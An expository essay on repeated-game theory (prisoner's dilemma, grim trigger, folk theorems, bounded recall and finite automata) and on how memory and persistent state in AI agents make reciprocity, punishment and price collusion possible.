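# Memory and persistent state in AI agents as a condition for reciprocity, punishment and collusion

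## Repeated games, histories and what an agent can carry between rounds

An AI assistant that deals with other parties on someone's behalf will often meet the same counterpart more than once. Suppose two assistants agree on a Monday to swap delivery slots, and one takes the other's slot while keeping its own. On Thursday they meet again. If the cheated assistant has a record of Monday's dealings, it can refuse to swap, insist on receiving first, or keep its own slot this time. If it has no record, it can't tell the cheat from an honest partner and will treat both the same way.

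Game theorists study ongoing interactions between the same players as repeated games. Their best-known result is that the prospect of later reward and punishment can make cooperation worthwhile even between players who care only about their own payoffs. This result requires players to know what happened earlier. Theorists could mostly take that for granted with people and firms, but developers can supply, lengthen, edit or leave out an AI agent's memory. A record that lets two assistants keep a fair bargain could also let two pricing programs keep prices high at their customers' expense.

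### The prisoner's dilemma

The slot swap is an instance of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private advantage and joint benefit. Say that a slot is worth 1 to the client who already holds it and 2 to the other client. Each assistant decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hand its slot over (cooperate, or C) or to keep it (defect, or D). The payoffs, with the first assistant's listed first, are:

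| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). If both defect for this reason, each earns 1, when each could have earned 2 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the same structure with a story about two people who each prefer the other's cap, and traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues sometimes cooperated. John Nash's notion of equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, had predicted that the players would defect in every round. Nash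 commented on a draft of the report that the result was not evidence against defecting in a single round, and he sketched how cooperation could be an equilibrium if the players never knew which round was the last.

### Histories, strategies and the weight of the future

The *stage game* is the single round that players repeat. A *history* is the record of what all players did in earlier rounds, as far as a given player can observe it. A *strategy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, including the empty history before the first round. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011) write this rule in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* as a function f: H → A from the set of histories to the set of actions.

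A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 possible histories after one round and 16 after two. A strategy for a three-round game must therefore specify an action in 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 situations, which allows more than two million strategies even if players never randomise. One of these is "always defect", which chooses the same action after every history. A strategy is *history-dependent* if its choice of action changes with the history, as it must in any strategy that rewards or punishes past behaviour.

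A strategy also specifies what an agent would do after histories that never occur. If a threat of retaliation works, nobody defects and nobody retaliates, so an observer sees only cooperation. This makes it hard to tell from ordinary play whether two agents are cooperating because of a threat or out of fixed habit.

How much a threat matters depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A player who receives 2 in every round values the total at 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). The same number can stand for the chance that play continues after each round, in which case δ = 0.5 means two rounds on average and δ = 0.9 means ten. The lack of a known last round is important because players who both know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no future cooperation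 to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that defection in every round is then the only equilibrium, although a small doubt about the other player's rationality can restore cooperation if the game is long enough.

*Monitoring* refers to what players can observe of each other's past actions. Under perfect monitoring, each player learns exactly what the others did. Under noisy public monitoring, all players receive the same imperfect signal, and under private monitoring, each receives a signal that the others do not see. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gives secret price-cutting as an example of private monitoring. A seller whose sales fall may suspect a rival's hidden discount,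 but the rival does not know what the seller has noticed, so the players lack a common history on which to coordinate a response. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports a laboratory experiment in which people sustained cooperation under all three arrangements, though with different strategies. Monitoring is separate from memory, since a player may observe everything and retain nothing, or keep a complete log of unreliable signals.

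### Grim trigger

The simplest history-dependent strategy that supports cooperation is *grim trigger*: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect in every later round. Suppose both players use it, and one of them considers defecting now. By continuing to cooperate it receives 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ). By defecting it receives 3 now and 1 in every round after that, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if

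2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12. At δ = 0.3, the figures are about 2.9 and 3.4, so the threat does not deter defection. A defector gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so the threat works only if the later rounds together weigh at least as much as the present one.

The threat is also credible. Players would want to carry it out, because once each expects the other to defect for good, defecting is the best either can do. No harsher threat is available in this game, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round. Fudenberg and Maskin use a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Below δ = 1/2, no equilibrium contains any cooperation, and at 1/2 many cooperative equilibria appear at once.

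### The folk theorem

Grim trigger sustains one outcome, permanent cooperation. The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it, covers many more. It shows that sufficiently patient players who can observe and remember play can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. In the slot game that minimum is 1. Two patient players can sustain an average of 2 each. They can also sustain a repeating cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and then only the first defects, for averages of about 2.33 and 1.33. The second player accepts this because permanent mutual defection would be worse.

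Fudenberg and Maskin prove the two-player case with punishments that end. After a defection, both players switch for a fixed number of rounds to the actions that hold the other down, and then return to the agreed path; anyone who breaks off the punishment early starts it again. In the slot game the punishing action is simply to defect. Two rounds of it deter a defection if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ of about 0.62, and three rounds bring the requirement down to about 0.54. Forgiveness is thus compatible with deterrence, at the price of somewhat more patience. It also requires each player to know how far along the punishment is. (With three or more players the theorem needs a further condition on the payoffs, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.)

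The theorem depends on memory as well as patience, though patience tends to get the most attention. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, summarises the result as cooperation when δ approaches 1 while the monitoring and the stage game stay fixed. Barlo and colleagues attribute the wide range of equilibria to the players' ability to condition their behaviour on the past without restriction. Even if an agent is very patient and observes its counterpart's conduct perfectly, the argument fails if no information about that conduct reaches the next round. The information needed is less than the full history, but how much is needed is a harder question.

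Folk theorems identify which payoffs are consistent with the players' incentives but do not predict which ones will occur, as Mailath and Olszewski (2008) stress in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*. "Always defect", for example, remains an equilibrium at every δ. Experiments with people still give the theory some support. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many laboratory prisoner's dilemmas and found that cooperation was more likely when an equilibrium could support it.

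The mathematics is also the same whether the cooperation benefits outsiders or harms them. The same table can describe two shops, with C as a high price and D as a low one that takes the rival's customers. Under grim trigger, each shop keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price forever. While both keep their prices high, the shops sustain a *supracompetitive price*, one above the equilibrium price of the one-round pricing game. This requires the same patience, observation and memory that the assistants needed in the delivery-slot example.

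### Recall, finite memory and memory-one strategies

A strategy has *recall of k rounds* if it can condition only on the last k rounds. Mailath and Olszewski's formal definition requires any two histories that agree over the last k rounds to lead to the same play. It also lets a strategy depend on the date, so a player who cooperates on even dates and defects on odd ones has recall of zero. A strategy has *finite memory* if it can be described as a machine with a fixed, finite set of internal states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the latest outcome. The current state may reflect events from long ago. Usage varies between authors, and Barlo and colleagues use "bounded memory" for what is called recall here.

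Grim trigger shows how a machine with few states differs from a player with limited recall. The machine needs only two states, "nobody has defected" and "somebody has", and it never leaves the second, so a single bit still records a round 3 defection in round 1,000. A player that recalls only the last five rounds stores much more information, one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible records, but it has lost round 3 by the start of round 9 unless the players' later actions reveal what happened.

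*Memory-one strategies* depend only on the previous round. Four probabilities describe such a strategy completely, apart from its opening move: the chance of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action listed first. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* both use this notation, which represents some well-known strategies as follows.

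| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for grim trigger is an approximation. If both players cooperated by mistake during a punishment, the memory-one version would resume cooperating, whereas the two-state machine would keep defecting.

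When two players use memory-one strategies, the probability of each outcome depends only on the outcome of the previous round, so the game is a Markov chain. If each player cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation (CC), the next round is CC with probability 0.81, CD or DC with probability 0.09 each, and DD with probability 0.01. Calculating these probabilities for all four previous outcomes gives the long-run share of rounds spent in each, and from that the average payoffs.

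*Tit-for-tat*, (1, 0, 1, 0), cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, the second against a field of 63 entrants who all knew the results of the first. Its reputation has since fallen somewhat. In a later tournament that closely replicated Axelrod's, it finished fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One weakness is that it recovers poorly from mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection, and they then take turns exploiting each other for an average of 1.5 each. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift would both defect once after the accident and then return to cooperation. Tit-for-tat is a useful reference point because an agent playing it needs to carry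 only one bit for each counterpart from one round to the next, together with some way of recognising that counterpart when it returns.

### What a language model carries over

A person playing tit-for-tat remembers the other player's last move without effort, but a language model does not retain it automatically. The model computes each answer from its input text and its weights, the numerical parameters set in training, usually with some random sampling. Running the model does not change the weights, so its action can depend on a history only if that history is in the input text or in the weights.

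The companies that sell access to such models describe them to developers in these terms. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request, since by default the service keeps nothing between calls. Both companies also offer to store the conversation. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request, too soon to cover a gap from Monday to Thursday. OpenAI's can persist across sessions and devices. With this storage, developers don't have to resend the past conversation, but the model still has to receive it as input, within the *context window*, the limited amount of text that it can read when it produces an answer.

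Model weights are a slower and less reliable way to carry information between rounds. A past encounter can change them only if someone later trains the model on it, and OpenAI does not train on data from its developer interface without explicit consent. Most agents in use therefore learn about earlier rounds from text, such as a transcript, a note in a file, a shared log, or a rival's current price on a web page. Under the definitions above, a prompt that contains the last five rounds gives the agent recall of five rounds, and a fixed-length note that the agent rewrites after each round gives it finite memory.

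The record of earlier rounds in a model's prompt need not be accurate. Anthropic tells developers that they can write the earlier assistant messages in a request themselves instead of using the model's own output. On Thursday, the same model could play tit-for-tat if the surrounding software puts Monday's exchange into the prompt, or treat every counterpart alike if it doesn't. A false entry in that record could lead the model to retaliate against a partner that had cooperated.

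## Why a stateless agent cannot reward or punish

A *stateless agent* carries nothing from one round to the next and receives no record of earlier rounds. Its input is therefore the same whatever its counterpart did before, and so is its choice, apart from random variation. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) describes the strategies open to such an agent as having recall zero, meaning that they prescribe the same action in every round, no matter what the other player does. A machine with one internal state can carry out such a strategy. The agent may still randomise, for instance by cooperating with probability 0.7, but that probability is the same after every history.

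### From constant play to the stage game

The slot game is easier to follow with its payoffs split in two. Each assistant starts with a slot worth 1 to its client. Handing it over costs the client 1, and receiving the other slot brings 2. A round therefore pays

1 − (1 if the agent cooperates) + (2 if its counterpart cooperates).

Payoffs that divide in this way are called additive, and *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) studies repeated games with such payoffs. The agent controls only one part of its payoff, the 1 it loses by cooperating. If it cares only about its own payoff, it has a reason to cooperate now only if doing so makes its counterpart more likely to cooperate later.

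Suppose now that the counterpart is stateless and cooperates with some fixed probability q.

1. The counterpart will cooperate with probability q in every later round, whatever the agent does in this one.
2. The agent's present choice therefore affects only its present payoff.
3. Cooperating pays 2q on average and defecting pays 2q + 1, so the agent should defect, now and in every other round.
4. If the agent is stateless too, the same reasoning applies to its counterpart. Each player's constant action must be a best reply to the other's, which is the definition of an equilibrium of the stage game.

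Only the figures in step 3 of the argument are specific to the prisoner's dilemma. *Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025), which follows a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, uses the same reasoning to prove the converse, that players who repeat a stage-game equilibrium after every history are always in equilibrium in the repeated game. Two stateless players without a clock can therefore sustain any equilibrium of the stage game, repeated every round, and nothing else.

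Grim trigger lowers a defector's payoff in later rounds. A stateless counterpart cannot do this, so a defector gains 1 in every round, whatever the discount factor δ. The total gain is 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99, so more patient players gain more from defecting. Two stateless players who each maximise their own payoff earn 10 apiece at δ = 0.9, half of what they would earn under grim trigger.

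An agent facing stateless opponents gains nothing from having a memory of its own. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that if a player's opponents condition only on the last k rounds, the player has a best response that also conditions only on those rounds, even if it could use the entire history. When the opponents are stateless, k = 0 and that best response is to play the same action every round. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) restates a related result by William Press and Freeman Dyson: for any strategy a player uses against an opponent with a shorter memory, some strategy with that shorter memory would give the opponent exactly the same score.

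The same conclusion applies to agents that have a complete record but ignore it. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, analyse Markov strategies, which depend on the past only where it affects future payoffs. In the slot game the past never affects them, because Thursday's payoff table is the same whether or not anyone cheated on Monday. An equilibrium in Markov strategies of a repeated game is therefore a stage-game equilibrium repeated each period, according to recitation notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Maskin and Tirole call the alternative "bootstrapping", in which each player conditions on an event only because the others do. Grim trigger is an example, since Monday's cheating gives the victim a reason to defect on Thursday only because both players expect it to change what the other does.

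### When only one side remembers

If a stateless agent always cooperates, a partner that remembers everything and maximises its own payoff will defect in every round. The partner earns 3 each time, for a discounted total of 30 at δ = 0.9, and the stateless agent earns 0. A partner that is unsure what kind of agent it faces can find out by defecting once and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

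If the partner is committed to tit-for-tat, however, cooperating lowers the stateless agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, which is worth 2δ today. Cooperating is worthwhile if 2δ ≥ 1, so the threshold is again δ = 1/2. If the stateless agent cooperates with a constant probability p, it earns an average of 3 − p in the first round and 1 + p in each later one.

| Stateless agent's constant choice | First round | Each later round | Total at δ = 0.9 |
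|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Cooperate half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 16 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 12 |

Steady cooperation is the best constant choice. The agent can't learn this from its partner's reactions because it doesn't remember them. Either its developer has to know in advance what kind of partner it will meet, or training has to build in the right habit.

This pair of strategies is still not an equilibrium. The tit-for-tat player earns 20 by reciprocating, but it could earn 30 by defecting throughout, because its counterpart will cooperate whatever happens. The arrangement lasts only if something prevents the tit-for-tat player from changing its strategy, such as an operator who has permanently fixed its program. In the prisoner's dilemma, one stateless player is enough to rule out cooperation in equilibrium. The player with a memory will defect in every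 round that the two actually reach. The stateless player then earns 1 − q per round, where q is its probability of cooperating. Since it could guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting, q must be zero.

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) reports a more general result by Ehud Kalai and William Stanford that supports the same conclusion. In most two-player games, players who do not randomise use equally complex strategies in any robust equilibrium. A player gains nothing from a complex retaliation strategy against an opponent that never reacts.

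A lack of memory is not always a handicap, though. In the game of chicken, with Modica's payoffs, two players who both give way get 6 each. If only one gives way, it gets 2 and the other gets 7, and if neither does, both get 0. A stateless agent that never gives way will earn 7 a round from a partner that chooses its best reply, since 2 is better than 0. Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* covers a richer setting, where the weaker player can use any of a class of finite automata, and shows that this player can sometimes "blackmail" an opponent of unlimited sophistication. In purely competitive games, the stateless player need not lose anything. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player that shows heads with probability one half gets the same average payoff against any opponent. *Global Behavior of Learning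 Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024) uses this property to study a player with memory against one without. Statelessness is a disadvantage mainly where the players have a joint gain to protect.

### Clocks and round numbers

Many agents have no information about earlier rounds but do have the date. Aumann and Sorin's definition of recall zero rules out using the date, while Mailath and Olszewski's definition allows it. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the example of a player who acts differently on weekdays and at weekends. Such a strategy depends on time but not on history, so the player does the same thing on Thursday whether its counterpart was honest or cheated on Monday.

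The argument for constant play therefore applies to each round separately. If neither player's later conduct depends on what happens now, both must play a stage-game equilibrium in this round, though it can differ from the last round's. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so a clock doesn't change how the players act in it. A clock can be quite useful in games with several equilibria because, by a theorem in the course chapter *Finitely Repeated Games*, any sequence of stage-game equilibria is an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game.

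Suppose two delivery assistants share a loading bay. The morning van earns 2 and the afternoon van earns 1, but if both arrive at the same time, neither can unload and both earn 0. Without a clock, the assistants can settle on the same one always getting the morning, or they can randomise and average only 2/3 each. With a clock, they can alternate mornings by even and odd dates and average 1.5 each. Neither gains by departing from this schedule, because both vans would then arrive at the same time and earn 0 that day. That immediate loss is the only deterrent, since an assistant that took the other's morning would face no consequences the next day.

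It can be hard to tell a clock from a record of past conduct. The MIT recitation notes describe a fishery whose users threaten to catch everything tomorrow if the number of fish is not exactly 137. The count depends on earlier catches, so it is evidence of past conduct, and an agent that reads it is not stateless in the sense used here. Conversely, a memory can serve only as a clock. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* defines self-reactive strategies, in which a player considers only its own last action. An assistant that alternates by checking what it did last time has this kind of memory and cannot use it to punish anyone.

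### Cooperation from disposition

A stateless agent may still cooperate, because training can give a language model a fixed tendency to do so. Experimenters have measured such tendencies by giving models no history. Two such agents would earn 2 each in every round, and their play would look the same as that of two tit-for-tat players until a defection occurred. A tit-for-tat player would then defect in return, while a stateless cooperator would keep cooperating.

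We can model a cooperative disposition by assuming that the agent values the other player's payoff at a fraction w of its own. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, which the agent values at 2w, so it is willing to cooperate if w ≥ 1/2. It needs neither memory nor patience to do so. This is consistent with the proof above, because these preferences change the stage game into one where cooperation is the best action in a single round.

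A counterpart that has no preference for cooperation will still defect against a stateless agent that always cooperates, earning 3 and leaving the agent 0. The agent cannot deter this, because it treats the counterpart the same way whether or not the counterpart cooperated last time. Unconditional cooperation can do well among similar agents, but how well depends entirely on which agents the cooperator meets. If the operator notices the losses and replaces the agent with a tougher one, the memory and the punishment come from the operator.

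### Reciprocity, cooperation and memory

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three claims: that reciprocity requires memory, that cooperation requires memory, and that memory is enough for cooperation. For example, the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* opens by stating that sustained cooperation "depends on players remembering past interactions", which is true of the conditional strategies the chapter studies but not of cooperation in general.

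Reciprocity requires some kind of memory, since rewarding or punishing a counterpart means treating it differently because of what it did. According to *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981), the step from a single prisoner's dilemma to a repeated one depends on being able to recognise a previous partner and remember something of the earlier outcomes. The agent doesn't need to hold this memory itself, because a log that it can read at the right moment is enough.

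Agents can cooperate without memory if cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round. Aumann and Sorin discuss a game in which each player gets 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Two stateless agents that always choose the first option are in equilibrium and get the best possible outcome. Contracts and mediators can make cooperation a single-round equilibrium in other games, and some learning algorithms have reached high prices in simulations with no record of past prices. The proof shows only that self-interested players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot cooperate in equilibrium unless something makes how they are treated later depend on how they act now.

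Constant behaviour can even help bring about cooperation where interests coincide. Aumann and Sorin assume each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton with limited recall, possibly one that repeats a single action for ever. If the game is long enough and has one outcome that is best for both players, every equilibrium without randomisation comes close to that outcome. In the proof, a player could imitate a "benevolent" automaton that always plays its part of the best outcome. The other player would experiment, work out what it was facing and join in. It would need memory only to learn, since no punishment is involved. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same experiment would teach the other player that it could defect safely.

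Memory is not sufficient for cooperation either. In Aumann and Sorin's game, the outcome that gives each player only 1 remains an equilibrium when players with perfect memory repeat the game. Players also need a stake in the future. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) consider one lasting player who meets a succession of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all previous play. If both sides move simultaneously in a prisoner's dilemma, the opponents defect because they play no later rounds, so the lasting player defects too. An AI assistant with a complete log of past dealings would be in the opponents' position if it cared only about the result of the current session. Cooperation becomes possible if the opponent moves first, because the lasting player can then punish a defection within the same round.

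A known last round has a similar effect. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* notes conclude that players in a prisoner's dilemma of known length defect in every round, whatever happened earlier, even though they remember all of it.

Cooperation also depends on what players can observe. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. This requirement is demanding, but reasonable if nobody knows exactly how patient the players are. In the prisoner's dilemma, when each player receives only private signals that are independent of the other's, the only outcome that meets it is defection in every round.

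A longer memory can also hinder cooperation. Aumann and Sorin's result fails if the automaton might remember a single offence for ever, because the other player may then be too afraid of permanent punishment to experiment. Thomadsen and Bhardwaj, in *Cooperation in games with forgetfulness*, find that forgetting can weaken firms' ability to punish, but under some conditions makes severe punishments possible.

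## How much memory cooperation requires

In the slot game, grim trigger can sustain permanent cooperation even if each player remembers only the last round and cooperates only if both cooperated in it. Once someone defects, both defect in the next round, and each round of mutual defection leads to another, so neither player needs to remember who defected first or when. The required patience is the same as with unlimited memory, δ ≥ 1/2.

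The rule works because neither player can end the punishment alone. If one player cooperates while the other defects, the outcome is CD or DC, and the rule prescribes defection after either. Mailath and Olszewski point out more generally that any one-sided departure from steady cooperation or mutual defection produces an outcome that occurs in neither pattern, so the players detect it immediately and can respond without information from earlier rounds.

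Longer recall makes milder punishments possible. Suppose the players cooperate if the last two rounds were both CC, both DD, or DD followed by CC, and defect otherwise. The third case lets them keep cooperating after a punishment ends. A defection then leads to exactly two rounds of mutual defection, the punishment that requires δ of at least about 0.62. With recall of one round, the equivalent rule is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after CC or DD. It punishes for only one round, so a defector gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in the next, and any impatience makes defecting worthwhile.

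Players who randomise can forgive defections however many rounds they remember. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) studies players who respond to the other player's last n moves and care about their average payoff over an endless game. For every n, there are "partner" strategies, which never defect first and against which no opponent can do better than to cooperate throughout, even an opponent with a longer memory. If a strategy considers only how many of the last n moves were defections, each remembered defection must lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. In the slot game, c is 1 and b is 2, so a player who remembers one round must cooperate no more than half the time after a defection, while a player who remembers ten rounds needs to lower the probability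 by only 5 percentage points for each defection.

A strategy that is too tolerant can be exploited. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting never triggers a defection and earns 2.5 a round. In evolutionary simulations with recall of up to three rounds, Glynatsi and colleagues found that longer recall raised cooperation when strategies could respond to the order of the other player's moves, but not when they could only count those moves.

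### Taking turns

Permanent cooperation is unusually easy to sustain. Suppose instead that the two assistants take turns, with the first handing over its slot in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. The outcomes alternate between CD and DC, so each assistant alternates between earning 0 and 3, for an average of 1.5 per round. They would earn more by cooperating in every round, but taking turns may be the best they can do in games where only one party can benefit at a time.

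With unlimited memory, a simple rule is enough: keep alternating as long as both players have done so in every earlier round, and otherwise defect for ever. A player whose turn it is to cooperate expects 3δ/(1 − δ²) from cooperating and 1/(1 − δ) from defecting, so the rule is an equilibrium if δ ≥ 1/2.

Barlo and colleagues show that the same rule fails for every finite length of recall. Suppose players recall three rounds, and the last three outcomes were DD, CD, DC. The DD breaks the pattern, so the rule prescribes mutual defection. But since the second player is about to defect, the first player can produce CD, the next outcome in the pattern, by cooperating. It earns 0 instead of 1 in this round, but the players no longer recall the DD. The last three outcomes are then CD, DC, CD, which look like unbroken alternation, so the players go back to taking turns. For δ above 1/2, this is worth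 more to the first player than defecting forever, so it will not carry out the punishment. Longer recall only delays the problem until the old deviation is about to be forgotten.

Having the rule forgive in exactly this situation doesn't solve the problem, because one round earlier the second player would foresee the forgiveness and cooperate to bring it about. If the rule forgives there too, the same problem arises another round earlier, and eventually the players must continue to alternate after every possible history. Then nobody has a reason to take a turn at cooperating. Permanent cooperation avoids this problem because both players have to change their actions at once to get from DD to CC, whereas one player alone can turn DD into the next step of an alternating pattern.

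The difficulty comes from the moving window rather than the amount of information, since a single bit recording whose turn it is to cooperate would be enough. The player whose turn it is cooperates, the other defects, and the bit changes only after the first player has cooperated. A player that skips its turn gains 1 but must still take that turn, so all its later earnings are delayed by one round. At δ ≥ 1/2, skipping is not worthwhile, whatever has happened before. An agent that keeps a short note up to date can therefore sustain turn-taking with a simple rule that would not work with a transcript of the last hundred rounds.

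With three or more players, a limited record may also fail to show whom to punish. Barlo and colleagues construct a game with a separate punishment for each of three players. Whichever player is being punished can deviate to produce the same outcome, α, and can keep doing so until the record contains only α. The others then can't tell from the record which of the three is deviating. Any rule they follow can single out at most one player, so at least two could escape punishment this way.

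### Signals in the record

As a solution, Barlo and colleagues propose that players go through a recognisable sequence of actions at regular intervals. A player who has just seen this *signal sequence* knows which phase of the game it is in and can ignore everything that came before it.

To take turns in the slot game, the players could repeat a 23-round cycle: CC twice, DD once, then DC and CD alternately, ten times each. The two CC rounds are the signal. Each player follows three rules.

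1. If the window contains the signal and every outcome since then has followed the cycle, continue with the cycle.
2. If the window contains nothing but DD, begin a new cycle with the signal, and complete the signal once it has begun.
3. Otherwise, defect.

Recall of 24 rounds is enough for patient players, because any 24 consecutive rounds of the cycle include a complete signal. After a deviation, both players defect until all 24 remembered rounds are DD, and then they start again. Neither can end this early, because CC requires both to cooperate. Without the DD straight after the signal, the players would go directly from CC to DC. If the player due to defect cooperated instead, the resulting CC would look like a fresh signal, and the deviation would go unnoticed.

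The signal slightly raises each player's average earnings, from 1.5 to about 1.52 a round (35 over the 23 rounds). A longer stretch of alternation would bring the average closer to 1.5 but would require the players to remember further back.

*Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) proves a general theorem in which this trade-off appears. The theorem covers every outcome that gives each player more than the minimum payoff the others could force on it without randomising. For any desired precision, there is a single length of recall, M, with which sufficiently patient players can come that close to any of these outcomes in equilibrium. M does not grow as the players become more patient. The players must observe each other's actions perfectly, but they don't need a clock, a shared random device or any communication. With two players, the game must have some outcome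 that is better for both than their minimum, and with more, the payoffs must meet the same further condition as in the ordinary folk theorem. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) builds on this result in its analysis of learning algorithms that set prices.

The construction would be simpler if players could also condition on the date. In Mailath and Olszewski's alternative, players treat certain dates as announcement periods. Every tenth round, for example, both cooperate if play has followed the agreed cycle since the last announcement, and both defect if it has not. A single player cannot fake a good announcement, and everyone can tell from that one round whether play has followed the cycle. Barlo and colleagues avoid using the date because they want to limit everything players can condition on, and the date grows without bound.

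### When one round can hold the whole past

Players who remember only the previous round can sustain many more outcomes if they have many actions to choose from. *Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) proves the folk theorem for such players if their actions are finely graded, as prices and quantities often are. Players can then encode the history of play in small differences between their actions.

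Suppose two shops normally charge $10.00 and respond to a price cut with three rounds at about $8. If they charge exactly $8.00 each time, a shop that remembers only one round cannot tell how many rounds of punishment are left. If they charge $8.03, then $8.02, then $8.01, it can tell from the last round's price. A change of a few cents barely affects profits, so it won't reverse a shop's preference for following the plan as long as that preference is strict. For two players, the theorem also requires a punishment that is bad for both at once.

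With only two actions, remembering one round may not be enough. In the slot game, no deterministic rule with one-round recall sustains exact alternation, however patient the players are. If both players defect (DD), one of them skipped its turn to cooperate, but a player who remembers only that round cannot tell which. If the rule is that the first player cooperates next, the second can skip every turn, earning 1 instead of 0, and the first will still cooperate in the following round, just as it would have anyway. If the rule picks the second player, the first can do the same. Responding with mutual defection fails because either player can restart the alternation alone, and responding with mutual cooperation would reward whoever skipped. According to Barlo and colleagues, one-round recall cannot support any efficient outcome in some games with few actions.

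### The cost of keeping a threat that nobody uses

The models so far limit players' memory but don't penalize them for using it. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studies what happens when players prefer simpler strategies. Each player chooses a machine with a finite number of states, preferring a higher average payoff first and, among machines that earn the same, the one with fewer states. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two states, and a strategy that punishes for three rounds and then forgives needs at least four.

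Even this slight preference for simplicity undermines cooperation. When two grim-trigger machines meet, both cooperate forever and neither enters its punishment state, so each player can remove that state without losing anything. The simplified machine always cooperates, and the other player's best reply is to defect. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and abilities that decay when nobody uses them. A developer who deletes retaliation code because it has never run would be making the same simplification.

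Rubinstein's solution requires that no player wants to change or simplify its machine at any stage of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves mutual defection and various mixtures of CD and DC, the outcomes in which only one player cooperates. Taking turns remains possible because a machine that alternates already has one state for cooperating and another for defecting. It can punish a skipped turn by staying in the second state until the other player cooperates, which requires no extra state.

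In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) let players choose their machines once, at the beginning, which makes cooperation possible again. Both machines defect for many rounds before they start to cooperate, and any later deviation sends them back to the start of the defections. Neither player can delete these punishment states, because every game passes through them.

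Many other outcomes are still ruled out. In games with two actions per player, equilibrium payoffs must lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table, so the players can mix CC with DD, or CD with DC, but can't combine the two pairs. The earlier cycle, in which both players cooperate for two rounds and then only the first defects, is therefore not an equilibrium. The second player cooperates in all three rounds, so it can use one state for several rounds and let the first player's moves, where they differ, determine what comes next.

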